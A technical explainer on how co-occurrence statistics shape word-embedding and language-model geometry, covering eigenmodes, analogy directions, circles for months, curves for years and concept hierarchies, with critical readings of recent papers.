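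The untied formula also has less experimental support than the tied one. Karkada and colleagues trained only tied models in their 2025 experiments. The word vectors in the 2026 paper have the form $\Phi\sqrt{|\Lambda|}$ because the team computed them by diagonalising M*, not by training two tables. Ordinary word2vec draws its random partners in a way that makes the target asymmetric. Two tables can fit an asymmetric target, but W and W′ then have different patterns, and the sign rule holds only approximately.

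If both tables are available and nearly balanced, the tied results can be applied to their average, (W + W′)/2, in which the negative modes cancel and the positive ones keep their full strength. For the example at k = 1, the average is 1.01 for "snow" and "ski" and −1.01 for "beach" and "surf", which is the best tied fit with d = 1.

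## Interpreting components and analogy directions

Because rotations leave the loss unchanged, a single column of a trained W has no meaning. In the 45-degree rotation of the four-word example, the first column runs from "ski" through "snow" and "surf" to "beach", which a reader could easily mistake for a scale from winter sports to beach holidays.

The principal components are better directions in which to look for meaning. They are the perpendicular directions along which the word vectors spread out most. In a fully trained tied embedding, they match the eigenmodes of M*, except that their signs are arbitrary and modes with nearly equal eigenvalues mix somewhat.

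### The components on Wikipedia

To see what a component represents, Karkada and colleagues listed the words whose vectors make the smallest angle with it. These are some of the lists for word2vec. The first three themes are their own labels.

| Component | Nearest words | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | jones, scott, gary, frank, robinson | biography |
| 2 | government, council, national, established | government |
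| 3 | adjacent, located, built, surface, bay | geography |
| 11 | combat, enemy, offensive, deployed, naval | warfare |
| 13 | britain, produced, anglo, ltd, welsh, sold | Britain and trade, mixed |
| 100 | il, northern, di, worker, laid, oak | none |

The simplified model (QWEM) gave the same three themes first and also had no clear theme at component 100. The order makes sense for this corpus, since Wikipedia has many articles about people, institutions and places. The first themes would presumably be different for another kind of corpus, such as a collection of recipes.

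The labels are less precise than they appear. The words behind "biography" are all personal names, mostly men's first names and English surnames, so "English-speaking men" would fit them equally well. The lists also show only one end of each component, although each mode has both positive and negative entries. They skip from component 13 to component 100, so they don't show where the themes fade out. Some fading is expected because weaker modes are noisier and mix more easily.

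### Perpendicular modes, overlapping concepts

Biography and government come out as perpendicular directions. It is tempting to conclude that the corpus treats them as independent concepts, but any symmetric table has perpendicular eigenvectors, including a table of random numbers. For two modes a and b of M*,

$$\lambda_a\, v_a^\top v_b = v_a^\top M^\star v_b = \lambda_b\, v_a^\top v_b$$

so if the eigenvalues differ, $v_a^\top v_b$ has to be zero.

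Suppose a corpus has two overlapping themes, with unit-length patterns a and b whose inner product is 0.5, and that the target table is $aa^\top + bb^\top$. Its modes are a + b, with eigenvalue 1.5, and a − b, with eigenvalue 0.5. These modes are perpendicular, and neither is one of the themes. Theme a has 75% of its squared length along the first mode and 25% along the second.

One concept can also produce two perpendicular modes. In an appendix, Korchinski and colleagues consider an attribute with three values, such as masculine, feminine and neutral. This attribute gives one mode with scores of 1, −1 and 0 and another with scores of 1, 1 and −2. Although the modes are perpendicular, a word's score on the first determines its score on the second.

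So there is no reason to expect a "gender mode" or a "tense mode". With the modes as coordinates, the difference between the vectors of words i and j has the entries

$$(w_i - w_j)_k = \sqrt{\lambda_k}\,\big(v_k(i) - v_k(j)\big)$$

Every mode on which two words score differently contributes to the difference between their vectors, and strong modes contribute more. "Went" and "going" differ in tense, but they also appear in articles on different topics, so the difference between their vectors reflects both.

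Karkada and colleagues found that a handful of the strongest modes account for most of each such difference vector. For verb tense, the words nearest to the leading modes include "government" and "appointed", "exports" and "sold", "ceremony" and "reign", and "languages" and "dialect". Karkada and colleagues connect many of these modes with history or change over time, though that description fits "reign" better than "exports". Perhaps these are simply the subjects that Wikipedia tends to describe in the past tense.

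### A shared difference and a lot of noise

Vector arithmetic solves analogies if "king" minus "queen", "man" minus "woman" and so on are all roughly the same vector. To measure how nearly they are, take N pairs with the same relation and stack their difference vectors as the rows of an N × d table $R_d$. The Gram matrix

$$K_d = R_dR_d^\top$$

then contains all the inner products between the differences. If the N differences are identical, it has one non-zero eigenvalue. If they are unrelated, its eigenvalues spread over a range.

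Karkada and colleagues computed these differences from the modes of M*, without training, and obtained smaller models by deleting the last columns. For each relation they found a single large eigenvalue above a broad group of small ones. Random-matrix theory predicts this shape for a fixed vector plus random noise. The noise alone follows the Marchenko–Pastur distribution: if its entries are independent with equal variance, its eigenvalues lie between

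$$(1-\sqrt{N/d})^2 \quad\text{and}\quad (1+\sqrt{N/d})^2$$

times their average. For 30 pairs in 128 dimensions, that is from 0.27 to 2.2 times the average.

The large eigenvalue comes from what the pairs have in common. If $\bar r$ is the mean difference vector, the ratio $N\lVert\bar r\rVert^2/\lambda_{\max}(K_d)$ is at most 1, and equals 1 when the mean accounts for the whole eigenvalue. The ratio was above 0.9 for every relation in the Google analogy set.

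The fit to the noise distribution is less convincing. Karkada and colleagues set the distribution's width by hand for each model, and about 30 pairs give only about 30 eigenvalues to fit. In the best fits, the noise had fewer effective dimensions than the embedding (64 for d = 128, and only 91 for d = 1,024). Karkada and colleagues suggest that the noise is stronger in some directions than in others, which seems likely given how much the $\lambda_k$ differ.

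A weak shared vector can also produce an outlying eigenvalue. In the random-matrix model, the eigenvalue separates from the rest once the shared vector's squared length exceeds about $1/\sqrt{Nd}$ times that of the noise, or 1.6% for 30 pairs in 128 dimensions. An outlying eigenvalue shows that the pairs have a common direction, but whether that direction is useful depends on how long the shared vector is relative to the noise.

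### Adding modes helps, then hurts

Karkada and colleagues measure that size with a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\mathrm{snr} = \frac{\lambda_{\max}(K_d)\;\mathrm{rank}(K_d)}{\mathrm{tr}(K_d)}$$

which is the largest eigenvalue divided by the average non-zero one. Write S for the squared length of the shared difference and Q for the average squared length of what is left over in each pair. When d is well above N and the noise is fairly even, the largest eigenvalue is about NS + Q and the trace is about N(S + Q), so

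$$\mathrm{snr} \approx \frac{NS + Q}{S + Q}$$

With 30 pairs and S = 1, the ratio is 15.5 for Q = 1, 6.8 for Q = 4 and 3.9 for Q = 9.

The first few modes add to S because the shared difference lies mostly along strong modes. Later modes add almost nothing to S but keep adding to Q. Karkada and colleagues accordingly found that the ratio rises with d and then falls, for relations including male–female, country–nationality and verb tense. Relations with a higher peak also had higher analogy scores, though they call the ratio only a coarse predictor. Training longer adds modes in the same order as increasing d, so a wide model can train past the point where a relation is clearest.

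However, part of the rise follows from the formula itself. When d is below N, the Gram matrix has rank at most d, so the ratio can't exceed d, and at d = 1 it is always 1. The ratio is also 1 when all the differences are identical, because the rank is then 1. It is therefore most useful for comparing models with d above N, where it later falls.

### Why analogy scores hide the damage

Analogy accuracy often stays high while the ratio falls. Karkada and colleagues found that the average cosine between the predicted vector, such as "king" plus "woman" minus "man", and the vector of the right answer drops sharply as d increases. But top-1 accuracy, the usual score, depends only on whether the right answer is closer to the prediction than every other candidate, and the other candidates also move away as d increases. When Karkada and colleagues divided the cosine by the highest cosine between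 the right answer and any word outside the analogy, the result stayed roughly level at large d.

Random vectors show how large this effect can be. Among 10,000 random directions in 50 dimensions, the one closest to a given vector typically has a cosine of about 0.5 with it. In 1,000 dimensions, the closest has a cosine of about 0.12. A correct answer with a cosine of 0.3 would therefore rank below the closest random vector in 50 dimensions, but well above it in 1,000. Real word vectors are far from random, so the highest cosine among the wrong answers falls more slowly as the dimension grows, but it still falls.

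The standard test also excludes the three words in the question as possible answers. In the four-word language, that leaves one candidate, so any embedding would score 100%. In a real vocabulary, it removes only three words out of thousands, but these are often the wrong answers closest to the prediction, because the prediction is built from them. A study of whether a relation is a direction should report the cosine or the signal-to-noise ratio alongside the accuracy.

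### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues explain why a shared difference should exist by deriving it from a model of the co-occurrence counts. They give each word $m$ yes-or-no attributes, such as royal and feminine, following psychologists who describe word meanings as lists of features. Every one of the $2^m$ combinations is a word, and each attribute independently affects which words appear together.

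If both values of each attribute are equally common, the co-occurrence ratio is

$$r_{ij} = \prod_{k=1}^{m}\big(1 + \rho_k\,\alpha_i^{(k)}\alpha_j^{(k)}\big)$$

where $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ is +1 or −1 and $\rho_k$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of attribute k. Two words gain a factor of $1+\rho_k$ if they agree on the attribute and $1-\rho_k$ if they don't.

A table of this form is a Kronecker product of m 2 × 2 tables, one for each attribute. To build it, we replace each entry of the first attribute's table with that entry times the whole table for the second attribute, and repeat for the remaining attributes. The eigenvalues of a Kronecker product are products of the small tables' eigenvalues, which here are 2 and $2\rho_k$. The table of ratios therefore has one mode for every subset of the attributes, with eigenvalue $2^m$ times the product of the strengths in the subset. The empty subset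 gives the all-ones pattern, a single attribute gives that attribute's own pattern, and a pair gives the product of its two attributes.

Pair modes are a problem for analogies because the parallelogram doesn't close on a product of two attributes. In a model with attribute strengths of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the product of the first two has strength 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so an embedding fitted to r learns it long before the third attribute.

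Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log r_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\Big[\tfrac12\log(1-\rho_k^2) + \operatorname{artanh}(\rho_k)\,\alpha_i^{(k)}\alpha_j^{(k)}\Big]$$

The first part is the same for every pair of words, and the second contains one mode per attribute, so no product modes remain. In the embedding, two words that differ only in attribute k always differ by the same vector, whatever their other attributes are, so every analogy holds exactly. This is true however strong or weak the attributes are, as long as the embedding has enough dimensions for all m of them.

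If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, the logarithm gains terms that each depend on only one word. The modes may then mix several attributes and the constant, but the vectors are still sums of attribute contributions, so the analogies still hold. Exact analogies therefore don't require modes that match the concepts.

The four invented words have two attributes, season and type (place or sport), but they aren't quite independent. That is why the pattern of "snow" and "surf" against "ski" and "beach" has an eigenvalue of −0.92 in the PMI table instead of 0. Keeping the average strengths, 5/6 for season and 1/8 for type, and making the attributes independent changes the ratios to 2.06 for a word with itself, 1.60 for snow–ski, 0.19 for snow–beach and 0.15 for snow–surf. The modes are then:

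| Pattern | r | log r | M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| all together | 4.00 | −2.40 | −1.70 |
| winter against summer | 3.33 | 4.80 | 4.02 |
| places against sports | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| snow, surf against ski, beach | 0.42 | 0 | 0.11 |

With every positive mode of r included, "ski" minus "snow" plus "beach" is closer to "beach" (squared distance 0.92) than to "surf" (1.67). With log r instead, the result is exactly "surf".

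Korchinski and colleagues prove their result for log r, but a tied word2vec model approximately fits M*, which keeps a trace of the product mode. When all three positive modes of M* are used, "surf" is still the nearest word, but only narrowly, at a squared distance of 0.43 compared with 0.46 for "beach". The trace shrinks quickly as the attributes weaken. If both strengths are 0.2, the product mode is 20% as strong as an attribute mode in r but only 0.4% as strong in M*. M* is therefore almost as good as the logarithm for weak associations.

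The paper describes the constant mode as having the top eigenvalue of log r. With balanced attributes, however, that eigenvalue is negative because $\log(1-\rho_k^2)$ is negative, so a tied model drops the mode. This doesn't affect the analogies, because a constant cancels when one embedding is subtracted from another.

### How the attribute model holds up

Korchinski and colleagues compared r and log r as targets on Wikipedia, using 10,000 words and 13 families of analogies. They added 0.01 to each ratio to keep the logarithm finite for word pairs that never occur together. Accuracy was higher with the logarithm throughout, and it levelled off at large d. In simulations with eight attributes, the logarithm gave 100% accuracy from d = 8 on, while the raw ratio did well only under special conditions.

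One of those conditions also shows how top-1 accuracy can mislead. With eight attributes of nearly equal strength, about 0.5, fitting r at d = 37 includes all the attribute modes and all the pair modes. Accuracy is perfect, but the parallelograms don't close. The predicted vector is at a squared distance of 4 from the right word, which is still chosen because the nearest wrong word is at a squared distance of 9.

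They then damaged the tables in several ways, first by multiplying every ratio by random noise. Accuracy for the logarithm stayed excellent even when the noise in log r had a standard deviation σ of about 1. For V words, the noise has eigenvalues up to about $2\sigma\sqrt V$, while those of the attributes grow in proportion to V. With eight attributes (V = 256) and σ = 1, the largest noise eigenvalue is about 32, while an attribute of strength 0.5 has an eigenvalue of 141. As d increases beyond the number of attributes, the embedding includes more noise modes, and analogies fail at around $d = \sqrt V/\sigma$. The signal-to-noise ratio declines in the same way on Wikipedia. For 10,000 words and σ = 1, the estimate would be about 100 dimensions, though noise in real counts is much less uniform.

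A second test dropped the assumption that every combination of attributes is a word. Korchinski and colleagues kept a random 15% of the 4,096 words that 12 attributes allow, which leaves about 2% of the table, and added mild noise. Accuracy was still excellent from d = 12 on. Random deletion is an easy test because the attributes of the remaining words stay nearly uncorrelated. In real vocabularies, the missing combinations follow patterns. For example, many verbs have a past tense, but no verb has a royal form. Correlated attributes would mix the modes, but without noise the analogies would still hold, for the same reason that they hold with unbalanced attributes.

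The third test explains an odd result from 2020. Chiang and colleagues found that "king" minus "queen" still resembles "man" minus "woman" even after every co-occurrence of "king" with "queen", "man" with "woman" and so on is removed. In the model, this removes one entry per row, which is a tiny change compared with the attribute's eigenvalue. The relation depends on how "king" and "queen" differ in their association with thousands of other words, such as "he" and "dress". When Korchinski and colleagues neutralised these entries in the Wikipedia table, accuracy barely fell.

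These tests support the mechanism, but they don't show that English is built this way. The Wikipedia comparisons mostly measure accuracy, and they don't identify the attributes or their strengths. The model predicts that log r has only about m + 1 non-zero eigenvalues, but the measured spectrum of M*, a closely related matrix, has no spike at zero. At best, then, attributes explain the strong modes, and something else accounts for the rest of the table. Korchinski and colleagues note that the model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form hierarchies.

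### The isotropic account

*RAND-WALK* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2015) gives an older explanation, based on a different model of how text is generated. A "discourse vector" $c$ represents the current subject and drifts slowly as the text goes on. At each step, the model produces word $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{c\cdot v_i}$, where $v_i$ is the word's hidden vector. The hidden vectors are isotropic, meaning they point in all directions about equally.

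Isotropy makes the mathematics tractable. The sum of $e^{c\cdot v_i}$ over all words, which normalises the probabilities, is then almost the same for every c. Two neighbouring words share nearly the same c, so their joint probability is proportional to the average of $e^{c\cdot(v_i+v_j)}$ over all directions of c. The exponent is approximately Gaussian with variance $\lVert v_i+v_j\rVert^2/d$, and the average of the exponential of a Gaussian is $e$ raised to half the variance. Hence

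$$\log P_{ij} \approx \frac{\lVert v_i+v_j\rVert^2}{2d} - 2\log Z, \qquad \log P_i \approx \frac{\lVert v_i\rVert^2}{2d} - \log Z$$

where Z is the normalising constant. Subtracting the two single-word terms leaves only the cross term, so the PMI is approximately $v_i\cdot v_j/d$. Levy and Goldberg had needed d to be large for a result like this, whereas here it holds at low dimension.

Arora and colleagues also identified a problem that earlier explanations of analogies had overlooked. When they fitted inner products to PMI, the average error was 17%. An analogy involves six inner products, and the right answer usually beats the runner-up by less than the error, so we would expect the method to fail.

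They argue that the errors average out because the vectors have far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words. Suppose that for every pair (a, b) with a given relation, the ratio of the probabilities of seeing a third word near a and near b depends only on the relation and the third word, apart from noise. Each of the n words in the vocabulary then gives one noisy linear equation for the d coordinates of $v_a - v_b$. If the word vectors are spread out enough, solving these equations by least squares multiplies the relative error by about $\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.07 for the 300 dimensions and 68,430 words in their experiments.

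The experiments supported this account. On 3 billion words of Wikipedia, the normalising sum for 1,000 random discourse vectors mostly stayed within 10% of its mean. The squared length of a word's vector correlated at 0.75 with the logarithm of the word's frequency, as the second formula predicts, although the correlation was much weaker for word2vec. Within a relation, the difference vectors had an average cosine of 0.51 with their leading shared direction.

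Squaring 0.51 gives 0.26, so the shared direction accounts for roughly a quarter of a typical difference vector, and the rest is specific to the pair. With 30 pairs, that corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 8.5 by the approximation above. Arora and colleagues had already found a common direction under a lot of noise, ten years before the random-matrix analysis. They also raised skip-gram's analogy accuracy from 70% to 80% by replacing each single difference with the leading direction of a cluster of similar differences. They call this cheating, because it learns from the other questions in the test. A version that instead finds similar pairs among the words' neighbours reached 74%.

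The account's isotropy assumption conflicts with the eigenmodes. Korchinski and colleagues point out that if word vectors have no preferred direction, the PMI table has d equal eigenvalues, whereas the real spectrum is broad. If the eigenvalues were equal, any rotation of the modes would do equally well, so there would be no first mode to learn and no biography component to name. A table of inner products also can't have negative eigenvalues, but roughly half of those measured on Wikipedia are negative. They also object that isotropy doesn't explain why the space would contain relations. Arora and colleagues add the relations through a separate assumption about probability ratios, which in the attribute model follows from the independence of the attributes.

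This criticism applies fully to the idealised model but only partly to the argument about noise. That argument requires only that the smallest singular value of the word vectors be a reasonable fraction of the root-mean-square one. Arora and colleagues measured 11 for the smallest and 34.3 for the root mean square. Squaring these values gives a tenfold difference in strength between the weakest mode and the average, so their vectors were spread very unevenly across directions, which the averaging argument allows. A follow-up, *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), relaxes the model by drawing the discourse vector from a Gaussian with an arbitrary covariance, so that some subjects can vary more than others.

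## Deriving circles, lines and trees from co-occurrence statistics, and testing them in language models

Yes-or-no attributes explain parallelograms such as king–queen–man–woman, but "March" and "1850" are positions on a scale. Language models arrange the months in a circle and the years along a curve. In their 2026 paper, Karkada and colleagues derive both shapes from one assumption about the counts, which they call translation symmetry. Words i and j have positions $x_i$ and $x_j$ on the scale, and their co-occurrence ratio depends only on the distance between those positions. "January" and "March" then have the same ratio as "June" and "August". Each entry of M* is computed from the ratio, so it is also a function of distance,

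$$M^\star_{ij} = C\big(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j)\big)$$

The function C is called the kernel.

The derivation also assumes that M* has no negative modes and that d is large enough for the inner products to match M* exactly. The shape of the twelve month vectors then depends only on the months' 12 × 12 block of M*. If we subtract the average month vector, the principal components of the twelve vectors are the eigenmodes of the centred block.

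On Wikipedia, the months nearly satisfy the symmetry. Karkada and colleagues plotted the entries against the interval between months and found that an exponential kernel fits well except on the diagonal. An appendix replaces M* with |M*| to allow for negative modes, and the months' block of |M*| has the same symmetry.

### Twelve months in a ring

Each row of such a block is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. A table like this is called circulant.

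For an invented example, let the kernel halve with each month of separation. "April" near "January" may refer to this year's April or last year's, so the kernel adds up all the ways round the calendar. The entries are:

| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 1.000 | 0.501 | 0.251 | 0.127 | 0.066 | 0.039 | 0.031 |

Give month m the score cos(2πm/12), which completes one cycle a year. The months r places before and after m have the same entry in its row, and their two scores add up to 2 cos(2πr/12) times the score of m. Multiplying the block by the pattern therefore returns the same pattern, multiplied by

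$$1.000 + 2\,(0.501\cos 30^\circ + 0.251\cos 60^\circ + 0.127\cos 90^\circ + 0.066\cos 120^\circ + 0.039\cos 150^\circ) + 0.031\cos 180^\circ = 1.95$$

The sine pattern has the same eigenvalue. For a pattern with n cycles a year and a kernel that shrinks by a factor q per month, the eigenvalue is

$$\lambda_n = \frac{1-q^2}{1-2q\cos(2\pi n/12)+q^2}$$

With q = 1/2, this gives:

| Cycles per year | Number of modes | Eigenvalue | Size of the coordinate |
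|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.00 | removed by centring |
| 1 | 2 | 1.95 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

The finite formula in the paper's appendix has an extra factor of 2/12, which would make all these eigenvalues six times too small. The eigenvalues of a table must add up to the sum of its diagonal, here 12.0, and they do so only without that factor. The factor doesn't change the ratios between the modes.

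The two once-a-year modes put the months on a circle of radius 0.57, in calendar order. They account for 43% of the squared length of the centred vectors, so a plot of these two modes alone leaves out more than half of it. The next pair of modes completes two cycles a year. Adding one of them as a third coordinate bends the circle into a saddle shape.

Any kernel that depends only on the interval gives the same sines and cosines. The kernel's form affects only their strengths, and with an exponential kernel the slowest waves are the strongest. Karkada and colleagues argue that the poor fit on the diagonal is harmless because it shifts all the eigenvalues equally. An equal shift preserves their order but changes their ratios. In the example, lowering the diagonal by 0.3 would make the first pair 2.4 times as strong as the second, instead of 1.95 times.

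### Years, which have two ends

Historical years don't wrap round. If the range starts at 1700, then "1700" has neighbours on one side only, so the block isn't circulant. An exponential kernel $e^{-|\Delta x|/\sigma}$ still has an exact solution in the limit of many evenly spaced years. Let x run from −1 to 1. Differentiating the eigenmode equation twice removes the sum over all the other years and leaves the equation of a vibrating string, whose solutions are again sines and cosines. The conditions at the two ends determine the allowed wavenumbers k. For centred vectors they are

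$$\tan k = -\sigma k \ \ \text{(sines)}, \qquad \tan k = \frac{k}{1+\sigma(1+\sigma)k^2} \ \ \text{(cosines)}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}$$

For an invented σ of 0.5, the first four wavenumbers are 2.29, 3.47, 5.09 and 6.48, with strengths of 0.43, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.09. Unlike the waves for the months, these waves don't complete a whole number of cycles over the range.

The first wavenumber is always between π/2 and π, so the first and strongest component reverses direction before either end of the range. For the years 1700 to 2020 with σ = 0.5, it peaks around 1970 and then falls. Sorting the years by this component would put 2020 in the wrong place, but a plot of the first two components shows all the years in order along an open arch.

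Plotting any two components against each other gives a Lissajous figure, the curve traced by two oscillations at right angles. The Wikipedia vectors follow the predicted figures closely, apart from kinks at the two world wars. So many articles discuss those years that they aren't interchangeable with other years, which breaks the symmetry.

### Reading off a date or a location

In 2024, Gurnee and Tegmark found that a linear probe can recover dates and geographical coordinates from the activations of a language model. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, with the weights fitted to known examples. Karkada and colleagues explain why a few components are enough. For many evenly spaced words on a ring or its D-dimensional equivalent, suppose that slower waves are always stronger. The best probe on the top r components then has a squared error, as a fraction of the coordinates'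 own mean square, of at most

$$\varepsilon^2(r) \le \frac{6}{\pi^2}\left(\Big(\frac{r}{\mathrm{Vol}_D}\Big)^{1/D} - \frac{\sqrt D}{2}\right)^{-1}$$

where $\mathrm{Vol}_D$ is 2 in one dimension and π in two. With ten components, the bound is 0.14 in one dimension and 0.56 in two. For large r, halving it takes twice as many components in one dimension and four times as many in two.

The bound falls slowly because a coordinate on a ring has to jump somewhere, as the month number does between 12 and 1, and smooth waves approximate a jump badly. A range with two ends, such as the years, has no jump. For the years with σ = 0.5, the first component leaves 8% of the squared error, and the first three leave 2%. In this ideal case, the error eventually falls as 1/r³ instead of 1/r.

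The test used the years 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, a probe learned from 60 random years and predicted 60 others. Karkada and colleagues report that the training error fell at the bound's rate of 1/r. The open range allows a much faster fall, so noise in the real vectors probably slows it. With 60 components, the probe could fit its 60 training years almost perfectly, and the error on the other years peaked. A probe is therefore informative about the geometry only when it uses far fewer components than it has training examples.

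For a two-dimensional case, they took the 48 contiguous US states and let the predicted entry fall exponentially with the distance between the states' centres. They found the modes numerically because the states don't lie on a regular grid. They chose the kernel's two parameters by eye. Its scale of 10 is too large for entries of M*, which can't exceed 2, but the scale doesn't affect the shapes of the modes. The strongest modes vary slowly from one side of the country to the other, and so do those of the Wikipedia vectors. Vectors with fewer dimensions showed the geography more clearly.

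### Deleting the months' own entries

If the circle came only from how often months appear near each other, removing that information should destroy it. To test this, Karkada and colleagues set $P_{ij} = P_iP_j$ for every pair of months, which makes the month-month block of M* zero. The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment edits 144 of the 625 million cells in a table. Deleting sentences would also have changed how often the months co-occur with other words.

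They then built 1,000-dimensional vectors for all 25,000 words from the edited table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products of their vectors closely matched the deleted entries. They left "May" out of the principal component analysis because it is also a common verb, so its vector mixes the two meanings.

Embeddings with fewer dimensions than words are essential here. In the idealised theory, vectors with enough dimensions to match M* exactly would reproduce the zeros as well. A smaller model keeps only the strong modes, and seasonality is strong because many words share it. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. For an eigenmode v, the score of word i satisfies

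$$\lambda v_i = \sum_j M^\star_{ij}v_j$$

so January's score depends on its entries with every seasonal word, and only a few of those words are months.

To put a number on this, Karkada and colleagues suppose that each word has a favourite time of year $t_i$, and that its frequency at time t is $P_i\,(1+g(t-t_i))$. If two words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

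$$r_{ij} = 1 + \frac1T\int_{-T/2}^{T/2} g(u)\,g(u+t_i-t_j)\,du$$

where T is one year. The result depends only on the interval between the two favourite times, so the symmetry follows from the model. Suppose 1,000 words spread evenly over the year are each 50% more common than average at their peak and 50% rarer half a year later. Then r varies only between 0.875 and 1.125, yet each of the two once-a-year modes has an eigenvalue of about 62. The months' own block has a largest eigenvalue of only 0.75. Deleting it removes 12 of the 1,000 terms in January's sum and changes the month's score by about 1%.

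In general, when a table changes, its modes rotate by an angle of at most roughly the size of the change divided by the gap to the other eigenvalues. As the number N of seasonal words grows, the gaps grow in proportion to N while the deleted block stays the same size, so for a fixed d the deletion has no effect in the limit. This argument assumes that season is the only signal in the table. A second model adds yes-or-no attributes that influence co-occurrence independently of the season. In its PMI table, seasons and attributes occupy perpendicular sets of modes, so the circle remains.

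Controls support this explanation. The months again formed a circle when the table contained only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the month block still set to zero. When the seventeen number words from "one" to "seventeen" replaced the seasonal words, the months came out in the wrong order. There were more number words than seasonal words, so the shared season made the difference, not the size of the table. Karkada and colleagues found seasonal words by comparing each word's vector with those of the months, so these words were bound to carry some calendar information. But the error also fell as they added more random words, though more slowly than with seasonal words.

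### Trees of concepts

Owls are a kind of bird, and birds are a kind of animal. WordNet, a hand-built database of English, records such relations as a network, and its distances can replace intervals of time. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart assume that the average entry of M* is positive and falls with the number of steps between two words. They fitted the curve

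$$f(\text{steps}) = 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,\times\,\text{steps}}$$

to the Wikipedia counts. This gives 1.97 for a noun with itself, 0.57 for a noun and its parent, and 0.17 for two siblings. The first value is close to the maximum of 2, perhaps partly because they deleted everything but nouns from the corpus first, so a repeated noun is more likely to fall within the window.

Consider a tree of seven words in which "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". With the fitted curve, its strongest modes are:

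| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| all seven words with the same sign | 3.47 |
| plant, flower, tree against animal, bird, fish | 2.71 |
| flower against tree | 1.80 |
| bird against fish | 1.80 |

The other three eigenvalues are 1.73, 1.20 and 1.06, and their patterns contrast general words with specific ones.

The tree's symmetry determines the patterns. If a pattern has opposite signs on two sibling branches, any word outside those branches is equally far from both, so their contributions to that word cancel and the split doesn't spread to the rest of the tree. The broad split is stronger because, for each word in it, the contributions from related words on the same side add up.

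Nava and Wyart prove that this order holds for every positive, decreasing curve on a complete binary tree. The strongest mode has the same sign everywhere, and the leading split at a higher branching point is at least as strong as the leading split below it. An appendix extends the ordering of the splits to trees with more branches per word. Splits at the same level are equally strong, so they can mix in real data, for example "flower against tree" with "bird against fish". The result is only approximate for WordNet's branches, which are irregular.

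The test of the theory used complete binary trees of 15 words sampled from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each of 21 root words. It measured the overlap between the subspaces spanned by the top k predicted modes and the top k measured modes, as in the check of trained word2vec. The measured vectors came from the 2,048 strongest positive modes of M*, with no training. On average, the overlap was clearly higher than after shuffling words across the whole vocabulary, and higher than after shuffling them within each tree. It also stayed above both baselines when a power law replaced the exponential. Since the vectors and the fitted curve both come from M*, the test mainly shows that the average trend is visible in small groups of words despite the noise in individual entries.

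### The same shapes in language models

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text before it. Its training involves no table of word pairs, so the theory's predictions may not carry over to it. Karkada and colleagues recorded activations from Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with two billion parameters, taking the vector of 2,304 numbers at the last token of each prompt. The prompts were "The month of the year is", "In the year" and "The location of the US state", followed by a month, a year and a state respectively. For the states, they also tested EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that turns a whole text into one vector of 768 numbers.

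In Gemma 2 2B, the months form a circle and the years an open curve, as in the Wikipedia vectors. In both models, the leading modes for the states vary slowly across the map. The disagreements are also informative:

| Case | What differs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Years in Gemma 2 2B | 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors | the model reads years digit by digit |
| States in Gemma 2 2B | the strongest mode picks out names like "West Virginia" and "New York" | these names have two tokens |
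| "May" in Gemma 2 2B, without a prompt | it is off the circle in every layer | the word has another meaning |
| Wikipedia vectors | the theory predicts relative mode sizes but usually not absolute ones | the fit uses M*, while the vectors depend on \|M*\| |

The state maps leave out the two-token mode. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, its displacement shrinks from layer to layer. A word embedding can't correct this way because it has only one vector for both meanings of "May".

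The paper calls the agreement excellent, but for the language models this judgement comes from comparing plots by eye, with no measure of overlap. The map panels don't even share a colour scale. The two models are also closely related, both being from Google's Gemma family, and EmbeddingGemma was tested only on the states. Together they provide good evidence for the broad shapes but much weaker evidence for the details.

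Nava and Wyart's study of hierarchy is more quantitative. They examined the unembeddings of Gemma 2B (an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B), which are the vectors whose inner products with the final activation give the score of each possible next token. These inner products make the unembeddings the part of a transformer most like word2vec. Their overlap with the predicted modes was well above that for shuffled words. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with a bare word such as "Animal" as the prompt, the overlap was much weaker but still above the baselines. Pairwise counts may therefore explain the output vectors better than they explain the network's internal activations, although a bare word gives the network little context.

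None of these comparisons shows that a transformer factorises M*. Every kernel that depends only on the interval gives the same waves, so a circle in Gemma 2 2B shows that the inner products between months depend mainly on the interval. Many training methods could produce that. Comparing the strengths of the modes would be a stricter test, and an experiment that changes the training data would be stricter still. The deletion experiment changed the training data only for word vectors. The equivalent for a transformer would be training on text without any sentence that mentions two months and checking whether the circle still appears.

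### Other explanations for the same geometry

A rival explanation is that models learn these shapes because they are useful, which is how Park and colleagues explain hierarchies. They argue that a model should be able to turn "bird" into "fish" without affecting "animal", so the step from "animal" to "bird" should be perpendicular to the "animal" direction. It nearly is in Gemma 2B's unembeddings. Nava and Wyart repeated the measurement on vectors built only from their fitted curve and found the same near-perpendicularity, with more scatter. The pattern is therefore weak evidence for a mechanism specific to hierarchies, though it doesn't rule one out.

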